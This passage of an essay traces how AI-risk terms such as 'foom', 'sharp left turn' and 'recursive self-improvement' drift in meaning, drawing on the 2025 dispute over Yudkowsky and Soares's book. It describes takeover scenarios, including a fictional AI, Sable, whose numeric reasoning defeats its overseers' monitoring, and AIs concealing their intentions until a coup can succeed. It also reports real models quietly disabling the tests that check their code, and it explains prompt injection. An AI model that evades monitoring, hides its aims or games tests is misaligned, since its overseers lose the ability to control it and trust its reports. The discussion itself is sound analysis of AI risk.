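To check whether the book needs foom, Harms went through a summary of its argument by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. The first four points are that superintelligence will eventually arrive, that AI minds are alien to us, that training can't simply make them nice, and that nearly any AI will want power. Harms thought none of these depends on how fast AI improves. He admitted that slow progress might give people time to learn how to align AI, but thought an AI's mind would still be alien and hard to inspect. The fifth point is that people get only one chance to give a superintelligence the right values. Harms guessed that this was where Collier thought foom was necessary.

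They disagree about fewer questions than the first version of the review suggests.

| Does the book's argument need this? | Collier, after her comment | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that improves itself | Not necessarily | No |
| A single AI | The authors assume one | No |
| Fast progress | Fast but continuous progress wouldn't be enough | No, though slower is safer |
| A discontinuity | Yes, if doom is to be certain | No |
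| Only one chance, even if progress is gradual | Yes, but gradual progress would give several | Yes, and gradual progress still gives only one |

Collier moved to Harms's position on self-improvement when she wrote that the argument needs a discontinuity "even if it isn’t the classic intelligence explosion". Harms thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, and says that Yudkowsky does too. But Harms expects catastrophe even if AI improves fairly slowly, so challenging his forecast of a rapid explosion would do little to undermine his case for catastrophe.

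Harms has good evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume a single AI. They write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting to change strategy until doing so would succeed militarily. In the book's online material, they say that whether one AI will dominate is "a hard call". Harms had imagined several AIs taking off together in his 2016 novel *Crystal Society*. Collier could still ask why so many AIs would stay on the same side, as she did about the copies of the AI in the book's story. If some AIs sided with people, the number of AIs would matter a great deal.

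Collier and Harms also disagreed about how to read *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. Collier cited it for its competing AIs, which become more capable over several years and give people many chances to catch them misbehaving. Harms pointed out that *AI 2027* extrapolates existing trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. He is right that an explosion can be continuous, as hyperbolic growth is. But Collier's point was that people in the story fail for ordinary human reasons and might have succeeded if they had acted differently.

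The last two questions in the table are connected because whether the book's argument needs a discontinuity depends on how many chances gradual progress would give people. Collier accepts that gradual progress always gives several chances, and so concludes that the book's argument for only one chance requires a discontinuity. Harms rejects that premise, so he can accept gradual progress and still hold that there is only one chance.

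### The AI that changed overnight

Much of the discussion under Harms's post was about the book's fictional takeover, in which a company called Galvanic lets its AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight. Collier described Sable as waking up with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and with a plan for taking over the world within months. Harms said nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until after Sable has control of the planet. The story limits Sable's self-improvement to show that the book's argument doesn't require such an explosion.

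One commenter disputed almost every detail of Collier's account. In the book, AI models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, so Sable's desire to avoid it was not new. Sable's engineers, not Sable, had developed the method that let it reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Sable's greater ability came from three technical advances, which the commenter compared to the changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

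Collier accepted the correction about the engineers. She replied that Sable also learns to change itself during training to reason better, which no earlier model in the book can do, and that its thoughts become unreadable to its overseers. The commenter agreed that deliberately improving itself was a new ability and "in some sense discontinuous". Another commenter thought Collier's objection worked just as well with the correction, because Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring at the same time.

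The story therefore seems to contain a jump, as Collier says, but no runaway explosion before the takeover, as Harms says. But a jump in the story doesn't show that the argument requires one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), also found it somewhat implausible that Galvanic would increase the scale of Sable's thinking so suddenly. He expected a real company to increase it in steps, if only for practical reasons, but added that things probably still wouldn't have gone well if the company was as careless as he expects.

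### One chance or several?

Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people detect so late that they have time for only one attempt to deflect it. They already have spacecraft and know a great deal that would help, but they couldn't try again after a miss, because it would kill everyone. This is a good answer to Collier's claim that "one shot" assumes present AIs can't teach us anything, because experience can be relevant even when the final attempt has to work the first time.

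But the comparison also shows what Collier might hope for. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit, as practice for deflecting a dangerous one. What NASA learned should carry over fairly well because an asteroid doesn't behave differently when a collision would matter, whereas an AI might. In a passage that *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprints, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI people can test safely doesn't see a realistic option of killing everyone, while the one that must already be safe does. They apply this argument to systems of many AIs as well as to single ones, and it doesn't depend on how long the change from one situation to the other takes.

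Harms also tried to give the strongest version of Collier's argument. In that version, if AI develops smoothly, people will spend some time with systems about as intelligent as humans and can learn from those systems' failures, as video game players practise on weak enemies before facing the final one. Harms saw some truth in this and thought a long period of practice would be very useful. But he denied that it would give people more than one shot at aligning a superintelligence, because they would be learning from failures on related and probably easier problems.

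Suppose the critical attempt would have a 50 per cent chance of failing without any practice, and that people study nine generations of weaker AI beforehand. If each generation reduces the remaining chance of failure by a fifth, the critical attempt will have about a 7 per cent chance of failing. If each reduces it by only a fiftieth, the chance will still be about 42 per cent. Both cases involve one critical attempt, and progress might look equally smooth in both. Harms and Collier could therefore agree on the number of chances and still disagree about how much practice would help.

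Collier also objected to Harms's definition of the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. She replied that such a system can take over by definition, but that this doesn't show every misaligned superintelligence could. Whether an AI can take over also depends on what people and other AIs do to stop it. She expected there to be a very wide range of AIs that are better than human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and people might learn a lot from failures within that range.

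Collier's example was biology, which plays a large part in the book's scenario. An AI might design a dangerous organism but lack the data to predict how it would behave. All the biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that this could work without many slow real-world experiments. She admitted they might be wrong. If they are right, greater intelligence alone won't quickly get an AI to the point where its failures are no longer survivable.

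She also asked why, if Sable's behaviour is only a more intense version of what people have already seen in models such as Claude 3.7, studying those models would not help Galvanic contain Sable. Harms answered that such work is useful but insufficient. He imagined Yudkowsky saying that someone can spend a long time on a problem that is too hard and get nowhere near solving it. This position is coherent, but it needs evidence about how hard alignment is, which the asteroid comparison can't provide.

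The evidence available in 2025 was mixed. Collier pointed to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had tried to break up a journalist's marriage. By the time she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million users a week, and openly hostile behaviour like Sydney's was extremely rare. Harms thought this was too low a standard, since AI systems were still quietly disabling the tests meant to check their code. A commenter added that companies had known of such cheating in several models before release but had not been able to fix it in time. These examples show that developers can correct some faults in present models and struggle with others, but not how well the corrections will work on an AI that could take over the world.

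Matthew Barnett, who had catalogued the meanings of takeoff in 2020, went further than Collier in the discussion under Harms's post. He denied that there would be any single AI that people must align on their first try. He compared AI to genetically engineered humans, who might become a little smarter and more capable with each improvement in the technology. They would gradually take over companies and governments, but nobody could point to the moment when someone built "the superhuman". In a similar transition to AI, he thought, companies could release imperfect systems, observe their failures and correct the next versions.

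One reply was that the argument concerns the first "sufficiently critical try", meaning the first time a failure of alignment would make people lose control of the world, whether or not anyone calls the system a superintelligence. Barnett could still answer that no such try will occur because people will always be able to contain the latest failure. Another commenter thought people might pass the point of no return without noticing, long before AI openly takes power. Five years earlier, little of the stock market's value had depended on AI, but people in the same discussion were now citing the market's value as a reason not to ban AI development. Barnett's argument is strongest if people notice problems and remain able to correct them. Slow progress may give them several chances to do so, but they can't use those chances if they have become too dependent on AI to change course.

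Shlegeris based his case for learning from weaker systems on how the world might change before superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence might be several decades away, and by then people might have used fairly powerful AI for some time and researchers might have much more experience of getting AIs to do what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that these changes won't affect the outcome, and Shlegeris thought they had said almost nothing about this. One commenter compared his hopes to alchemists landing on the Moon at the first attempt after about three years of work with AI assistance, and called such a plan only "moderately crazy".

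Collier and Harms came closest to agreeing on whether superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. Collier didn't think gradual progress would definitely save people, only that there was a strong argument it might. She would have accepted the claim that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high risk of killing everyone. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove everyone will certainly die, and said nobody can easily know how good alignment methods will be when the first superintelligence arrives. Without using the word "foom", he said their most important remaining disagreement was probably about whether a misaligned superintelligence could take over the world.

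### MacAskill's review

The philosopher William MacAskill separated some of the same questions in his review of the book. In passages that a reader quoted under Harms's post, he wrote that sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, though AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. He also distinguished having to get alignment right on the first critical try from being unable to learn anything beforehand, and agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky often confused the two. MacAskill expected people to use each generation of AI to help align the next.

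Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in late September that the book wasn't about whether takeoff is continuous. He called its disaster story a soft takeoff, because AI in the story stalls at around human level. Collier had found a radical discontinuity in the same story. They could both be right if Sable, the story's AI, improves abruptly overnight and then makes little further progress until it has won.

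Bensinger also explained why he thought gradual progress wouldn't help much. He used the analogy of a ruler who tries to prevent a coup by giving his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general's behaviour while he is too weak for a coup may not show what he'll do once he is strong enough. Like Harms, Bensinger said that present alignment work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident of this, given that people might have help from AI and might find ways to buy more time.

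The distinctions therefore helped Bensinger and MacAskill reach the same disagreement as Collier and Harms, but didn't prevent a serious misunderstanding about policy. Bensinger thought MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. MacAskill firmly denied this and said he wanted society to have the option of slowing AI development down. The misunderstanding came partly from MacAskill's sentence about regulating computing power, which he agreed was poorly worded.

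## Why the meanings shift and what has been tried against it

People who knew the field well made most of the changes to these terms. Journalists gave "foom" its loosest meaning, but alignment researchers redefined "slow takeoff" and "sharp left turn", and staff at AI companies widened "recursive self-improvement". The table compares these four cases with the 2025 dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

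| Case | Original claims | What later uses dropped or added | Who made the change | Misunderstanding that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Foom" | An AI redesigns itself within weeks, inside one project, and gains decisive power | Many drop the single project. CNBC also drops self-improvement and speed, and adds that it will be too late to save humanity | Yudkowsky, his critics and readers, then the press | A Go program was evidence of something like foom to Yudkowsky and almost irrelevant to Hanson |
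| "Slow takeoff" | The step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries (Bostrom) | Christiano drops the length of time and adds a test of economic growth | A fellow researcher | Readers expected more time than Christiano did |
| "Recursive self-improvement" | An AI alters its own design and so gets better at altering it | Many count AI tools that speed up human researchers | AI company staff, other commentators and reporters | Amodei wrote that it was starting, three months after two colleagues wrote that it had not arrived |
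| "Sharp left turn" | Capabilities generalize far, alignment does not, one transition causes both, and the result can threaten the world | Caballero drops alignment. Others add suddenness or treachery | Fellow researchers and commenters | A commenter argued against an overnight disaster, while Byrnes expected a change over a couple of years |
| The 2025 book dispute | Foom in its 2008 sense | Collier drops self-improvement and keeps the sudden jump | A critic | Harms answered a claim about an intelligence explosion that Collier then withdrew |

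The last case differs from the others because Collier did not change what "foom" means. She chose a stronger word than she could defend, and then replaced it.

### Learning a word from other people

A commenter on Raemon's LessWrong post *Avoiding Jargon Confusion* wrote that most people learn a term from other people rather than from its source. Raemon had watched this happen to "Schelling point", which first meant a place that people would each choose if they had to meet but couldn't communicate. Some people jokingly applied it to places they had agreed on aloud. Others took the joking use to be the real meaning, and it became hard to tell who knew the original idea.

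People can also recognize a term without being able to explain it. At a conference in Melbourne, the software developer Martin Fowler asked how many of his listeners had heard of refactoring, a way of reorganizing a program in small steps that each leave it working (Fowler 2018, *The State of Agile Software in 2018*). Many raised their hands, but fewer did when he asked who could describe it accurately. Fowler, who had defined the term, complained of people who announced that their refactoring would leave a program broken for two weeks.

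A term that combines several claims is especially likely to lose part of its meaning as people repeat it. Suppose each person who passes on "foom" has a 90 per cent chance of keeping each of its four claims. The chance that all four survive is 66 per cent after one retelling, 28 per cent after three and 12 per cent after five. A term with only one claim would have a 59 per cent chance of keeping it after five retellings.

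"Foom" fits this explanation well. In 2011 a newcomer to LessWrong learned the word from another user, whose answer left out the single project, and in 2023 several websites published nearly the same faulty definition. "Sharp left turn" fits less well, because the reviewer who complained about the lost mechanism was describing people who had read Soares's post. "Slow takeoff" hardly fits at all, because Christiano changed its meaning deliberately and gave an exact definition, although second-hand learning may explain why readers missed the definition.

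Careless retelling also can't explain which claims people keep. Of the twelve uses of "foom" compared in the earlier tables, ten include speed in some form and only four include a single project. If people forgot claims at random, both should appear about equally often. Twelve hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that people guess part of the meaning from the sound of the word.

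### Popularity

In 2006 Fowler coined "semantic diffusion" for the way a word with a fairly good definition loses it as more people use the word. Willison quotes this definition in *Semantic Diffusion* and repeats Fowler's point that popular terms are the most vulnerable, because the chain of retellings keeps growing.

The programmer Simon Willison had found the phrase while complaining about "vibe coding". Andrej Karpathy coined that term in early February 2025, and Willison understood it to mean producing code with AI without reviewing it. Newspapers soon featured the term, and by 23 March Willison was seeing people apply it to any use of AI in programming. Karpathy replied that definitions would take time to settle, and that he himself used the term when he felt like the dog in a well-known animated picture, which inspects a car engine with no idea what it is doing.

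Popularity helps explain the loosest use of "foom", which appeared when a business channel wrote for a mass audience. It may also explain some of the confusion about recursive self-improvement after June 2026, though writers had already given that phrase several meanings. It can't be the main cause for "sharp left turn", because some readers in a small specialist audience were already using the term for jumps in test scores within three months of Soares's post.

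### Guessing from the name

Willison (2025) argued in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that people who hear a new term guess its meaning instead of looking up the definition, and adopt a meaning if it seems obvious. In 2022 he had coined "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit how AI applications mix their developers' instructions with text from strangers. He named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases that exploits the same kind of mixing. People who didn't know about SQL injection assumed he meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which he calls jailbreaking. He wrote a post to explain the difference, but joked that nobody had read it.

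The best support for this explanation is "slow takeoff", because the obvious meaning of "slow" is almost the opposite of what Christiano wanted to emphasize. The explanation also fits "sharp left turn". Most of Soares's argument would work for a gradual change, but a sharp turn sounds sudden, and later users added suddenness more often than anything else. In "recursive self-improvement", the word "self" could refer to one AI, a series of AIs or a whole company with its human staff, and each reading leads to a different meaning in use in 2026.

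A misleading name can also distort an argument. *Dreams of AI alignment*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, lists many examples, including "reward". In reinforcement learning, developers score what an AI does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Calling the score a reward suggests that the AI wants it, but an AI could learn the behaviour without caring about the score. Turner estimated that he had wasted about 3,000 hours on such confusions. He also believed that much of the case for expecting accidents with advanced AI came down to "subtle word games".

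Several readers accepted his point about names but rejected that conclusion. One defended an argument by Ajeya Cotra that relies on the idea of reward. He replaced the word "reward" with a description, roughly "whatever led to reinforcement in training", and thought the argument still held. Turner thought that without the word, Cotra's particular predictions about an AI's goals would be harder to justify.

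Although the replacement method didn't settle that case, it can make a weak argument obvious. Someone might say, "Takeoff will be slow, so researchers will have plenty of time." With Christiano's definition in place of the word, this becomes, "World output will double over four years before it first doubles in one, so researchers will have plenty of time."

### Missing words

People sometimes stretch a term because they have no other word for a nearby idea. Raemon's example comes from Donald Norman's book *The Design of Everyday Things*, which used "affordance" for an action that an object makes possible. You can touch a touchscreen anywhere, so the whole screen affords touching. But when designers drew a circle to show people where to touch, they began saying that they had "put an affordance" on the screen. Norman corrected them without success. He eventually concluded that they needed a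 word for the circle, and in the 2013 edition he gave them "signifier".

Two of the AI terms seem to have shifted because people lacked a name for something related. Yudkowsky had no word for very rapid gains without self-redesign, so in 2017 he stretched "foom" to cover things that looked like foom. By 2026, people needed a short name for the speed-up that AI tools give to human researchers, and they borrowed "recursive self-improvement". Clark's "prosaic" and Amodei's "full" came later to distinguish the versions. Raemon recommends supplying such companion words from the start. One commenter doubted that this would delay drift by more than a few weeks, and couldn't see how to apply it to a post he was writing about types of risk.

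### Who gains from a double meaning

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that ambiguity often benefits the people who use it. Polysemy means that one word has several related senses, and they call it strategic when a speaker benefits from different audiences understanding the word differently. They coined "glosslighting" for using a technical term that evokes a familiar meaning while keeping a narrower definition to fall back on. "Alignment", for example, suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, but developers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match people's expressed preferences.

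LaCroix and colleagues require only that the misunderstanding was foreseeable and that institutions reward the ambiguous word, not that the speaker intended any of this. Leaving out intent makes the theory more realistic, since few researchers set out to mislead anyone. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any successful technical term taken from ordinary language will have a foreseeable second meaning and benefit somebody.

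The software industry offers a clearer case. According to the blog post *semantic diffusion* (2006), after researchers coined the phrase "software architecture" in 1992, software firms quickly began claiming to have one, even if their programs were crudely designed. A firm could gain customers by using an admired term without doing the work it described.

Of the five cases, only "recursive self-improvement" fits this theory reasonably well. AI companies can attract attention and money with a phrase that suggests runaway progress, then explain that they only mean AI that helps their engineers. But Amodei used the phrase while calling for slower development, and he stated the weaker meaning openly. LaCroix and colleagues would probably answer that frightening predictions also generate hype, because they think utopian and catastrophic stories both help attract capital. If a company gains from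 both boasts and warnings, its statements alone can't show whether the theory is true.

Their evidence is mainly quotations from research papers, product pages and headlines. They also cite a study which found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, but the study doesn't show that any particular word misled those people. They discuss "alignment" and "superintelligence" but none of the terms in the table.

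A milder kind of gain is more plausible for the others. In the discussion of *Avoiding Jargon Confusion*, one reader thought short words feel more fundamental, so "FOOM" was probably a wise choice. Raemon considered exaggeration the hardest cause of drift to fight. Collier's first version fits that description, but she admitted the exaggeration, whereas someone protecting a double meaning would have said they meant the narrower thing all along.

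### When a new meaning is better

The first definition of a term isn't always the most useful one. Nick Bostrom defined an "infohazard" broadly enough to include true information that is dangerous in the wrong hands, such as instructions for a weapon. Many people now use it only for information that harms whoever learns it, or makes that person harm others. One commenter in Raemon's discussion preferred the newer meaning and thought that insisting on Bostrom's definition usually just confuses people.

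Some changes to AI terms were also improvements. Christiano replaced a judgment about when an AI is as intelligent as a human with something economists already measure. In his version of the sharp left turn, Byrnes dropped the 2022 post's comparison between evolution and AI training, which critics had attacked, and explained more exactly what kind of learning worries him.

"Foom" and "sharp left turn" were also loosely defined from the start. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of "foom" described a level of ability, though he used the word for an event, and readers of Soares still disagree about whether the "turn" includes the failure of alignment. When a definition is incomplete, two later meanings may both be reasonable attempts to complete it.

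Another commenter asked why drift matters, since specialists can keep using the technical meaning among themselves while everyone else uses a looser one. Someone replied that this works only when the listener can tell which meaning the speaker intends. In a discussion of AI progress, the strict and loose senses of "foom" often both make sense, and a newcomer doesn't know which speakers use the term carefully.

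### Choosing a better name

Several people in that discussion wanted names that contain more of their own definitions. One suggested that "costly signaling" is harder to misunderstand than "signaling". Another asks acquaintances what they think a name means before using it, and has often rejected a phrase as a result. This test takes little effort, and it would probably have shown that people misunderstand "slow takeoff".

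A descriptive name still has to compete with a more exciting one. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reprints Cosma Shalizi's view that the duller name would have left us with many fewer myths. According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy had coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding. The name did attract both, and people who want an argument to spread may also choose the more exciting name.

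Literal descriptions can also contain mistakes and opinions. In their table of replacements for popular AI terms, LaCroix and colleagues replace "hallucination" with output that diverges from the training distribution. But elsewhere they explain an invented citation as a statistically likely sequence under that same distribution. They replace "superintelligence" with "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory", which nobody could use to discuss a superintelligence that arose without scaling. Their replacement for "agent" is about a dozen words long, so writers would soon want an abbreviation.

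Willison tried the opposite approach with "lethal trifecta". People can tell from the name that there are three dangerous things but not what they are, and he hoped they would look them up. The three are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An attacker can steal data from an AI system that has all three, and removing any one prevents the theft. He has since said that the term has kept its meaning much better than "prompt injection" did.

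The meaning of "lethal trifecta" has not stayed the same everywhere. Envisioning's *Lethal Trifecta*, a glossary entry, credits Willison but lists untrusted input, sensitive tools and persistent memory. Only the first matches his list. Someone who relied on the entry might remove an AI's memory, believe the system was safe, and leave it able to send private data to an attacker. One bad entry doesn't show how most people use the term, but it does show that readers who look up an unguessable name can still find the wrong definition.

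The meaning of "foom" was already almost impossible to guess from the word, so a newcomer asked what the letters stood for, as Willison would hope. But other people answered with a phrase they had invented. One of Raemon's readers said that "Moloch", a name for coordination failures, has kept its meaning well, perhaps because the essay behind it is so widely known. An obscure name may therefore need a famous source that defines it clearly if it is to keep its meaning, and Yudkowsky's definition of foom was not famous or very clear.

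### Numbers and component claims

Numerical definitions have helped people who were already arguing. Yudkowsky largely accepted Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, so they could discuss what each expected and look for bets. Without a number, they might have spent longer arguing about what "slow" meant. The economists' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration separates two questions that "recursive self-improvement" had combined.

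Numbers help other readers less, because people remember the ordinary word and forget the number. An exact test can also draw an arbitrary line between similar futures. In the earlier example of human and AI output, two smooth curves fell on opposite sides of Christiano's line.

Stating the component claims avoids this because it doesn't force a complicated forecast into one of two classes. *the problem with the word alignment* describes how, when those claims are left unstated, the word can bring with it a whole model of AI risk, and often does. In that model, giving AI agents the right values is effectively both necessary for avoiding a takeover and sufficient for a good future. There are serious arguments for the model, but people lose sight of them when they treat it as part of the vocabulary. One reader of the piece on LessWrong preferred to specify each problem more fully rather than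 ask other people to change their terms.

The main drawback is the effort required. One participant in the discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment* tries to keep two meanings in mind whenever someone uses a loaded word: the one the speaker probably intends and the one he would intend himself. If either meaning makes the argument fail, he asks about it. He can hardly do this when tired, and suggested asking for a concrete example instead. For "foom", a listener could ask the speaker to describe one future that would count and one that almost would.

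Another participant wanted people to correct arguments and leave words alone until someone made a mistake. When he says "expectation", he means an average weighted by probability, and he didn't want to explain each time that he wasn't attributing feelings to a machine. Turner replied that he usually objects to a word only after he sees a reasoning error that matches it. This is a good rule for conversation, but a published essay needs more care because most readers can't ask its author what a word meant.

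The 2025 book dispute is the best example of splitting a term into component claims. Separating self-improvement from a sudden jump removed some of Collier and Harms's disagreements. But nobody knows how the exchange would have gone without that distinction, and similar distinctions didn't keep Bensinger and MacAskill from misunderstanding each other.

### Keeping the word or dropping it

Programmers have argued for years about what to do with "agile", which first meant a flexible way of developing software and came to be applied to almost any process. *Agile is Dead (Long Live Agility)* (2014) proposed dropping the word and saying that people develop "with agility". In 2018, Fowler said that a new word wouldn't solve the underlying problem, and that people should keep "agile" and explain what it stands for. He had been hearing complaints that agile was losing its way since about 2005, so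 defending the word had not worked quickly.

According to *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), a blog post about Fowler's essay, he thought that "object-oriented" and "patterns" had drifted in the same way and then recovered. If he was right, there is some reason to be patient with drifted terms, but "foom" may be harder to restore because no textbook or professional body teaches a standard definition.

Cunningham and colleagues stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term but kept it in their title, presumably so that people interested in the subject would find the paper. Public writers could similarly mention "foom" once, for readers who want to search for older arguments, and then describe the future they mean.

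Others object to "foom" because it sounds silly. When one forum writer dismissed it as a cute pet name, a commenter replied that people had taken plenty of silly names seriously, including "YIMBY", "junk bonds" and "Brexit", which the commenter recalled as a joking play on "Grexit". These examples address the complaint about tone but not the lack of precision, since voters argued for years about which kind of departure "Brexit" meant.

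### Can a community manage its language?

In one online exchange about AI terminology, someone who had worked in advertising for almost a decade called the problem intractable. He wrote that people in advertising also complained about their terms, and nothing changed because language and culture don't work that way. Matthew Barnett disagreed, arguing that most analytic philosophers, lawyers and scientists have adopted much more precise norms than people who speculate about AI alignment, so improvement must be possible if a field rewards it.

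A third participant thought Barnett was comparing one group's best writing with another's everyday writing. He said scientists are careful in the formal parts of their papers but much looser in discussion sections, lectures and private letters, where they do a lot of their thinking. He added that economists and philosophers often use terms inconsistently even in print.

Barnett is right that terms can be defined precisely, but his examples suggest that such definitions have limited reach. A contract can define "delivery", and a court can hold the parties to that definition, but this doesn't change what the word means to a courier. Forethought likewise defined "recursive self-improvement" for one paper. No court enforces definitions on a forum, and journalists have no duty to follow a forum's definitions. Editors and authors can therefore make individual documents much clearer, even if they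 can't control how the public talks.

### What the evidence consists of

The evidence for these explanations consists mostly of selected examples and complaints. Barnett reported confusion about "takeoff", and the reviewer thought that specialists had missed Soares's mechanism, but neither gave a count. Cunningham's twenty-eight passages come closest to a sample, but he was collecting definitions, and people who define a phrase probably use it more carefully than those who don't.

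Complaints also exaggerate how often terms are misunderstood, because a reader who misunderstands "sharp left turn" may start a long discussion, while one who understands it just keeps reading. Few writers look for terms whose meanings stayed the same, so it is hard to say whether AI terms drift unusually fast. Authors also edit old web pages, so a quotation may not match what readers saw at the time.

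One of Raemon's readers suggested studying 20 to 50 jargon terms to see whether self-explanatory ones drift less. Such a study could also test the other explanations.

| Proposed cause | What a study should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| People learn terms from one another | Writers who link to the source keep more of the original claims |
| Popular terms weaken | Terms lose claims fastest while their use is growing fastest |
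| People guess from the name | People who have never seen the term guess the same claims that later users keep |
| Speakers gain from double meanings | The same speaker uses the broad sense with outsiders and the narrow one when challenged |

Researchers could randomly sample uses of each term from each year, with separate samples for specialist forums and the press. For each use, they would code every claim in the term's original meaning as asserted, denied, not mentioned or unclear. They would also record any added claims, such as suddenness or disaster, the writer's role, and whether the passage links to a source. With 200 uses a year, the margin of error for a claim that appears in half of them would be about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change.

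Two people should code each passage without knowing its author or date. Their rate of agreement can mislead, because most passages will not mention some claims, so coders can often agree by chance. If each coder marks the single-project claim as absent in 80 per cent of passages, they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Actual agreement of 84 per cent would then be only half of the possible improvement over chance, since (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The researchers would need clearer coding rules before drawing conclusions about that claim.

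Coding texts can't settle what a writer left unsaid, so the researchers should also survey people. Foom's four claims can each be true or false, which makes sixteen combinations, and each can be written as a short story about the future. Participants would say which stories they would call a foom. If specialists apply the word to 80 per cent of the stories with a single project and 30 per cent of those without one, the single-project claim is still an important part of what they mean. If newcomers apply it to 60 per cent of both, that claim is no longer part of what the word means to them. Researchers can't survey the readers of 2008, however, so only the texts could show how the meaning has changed since then.
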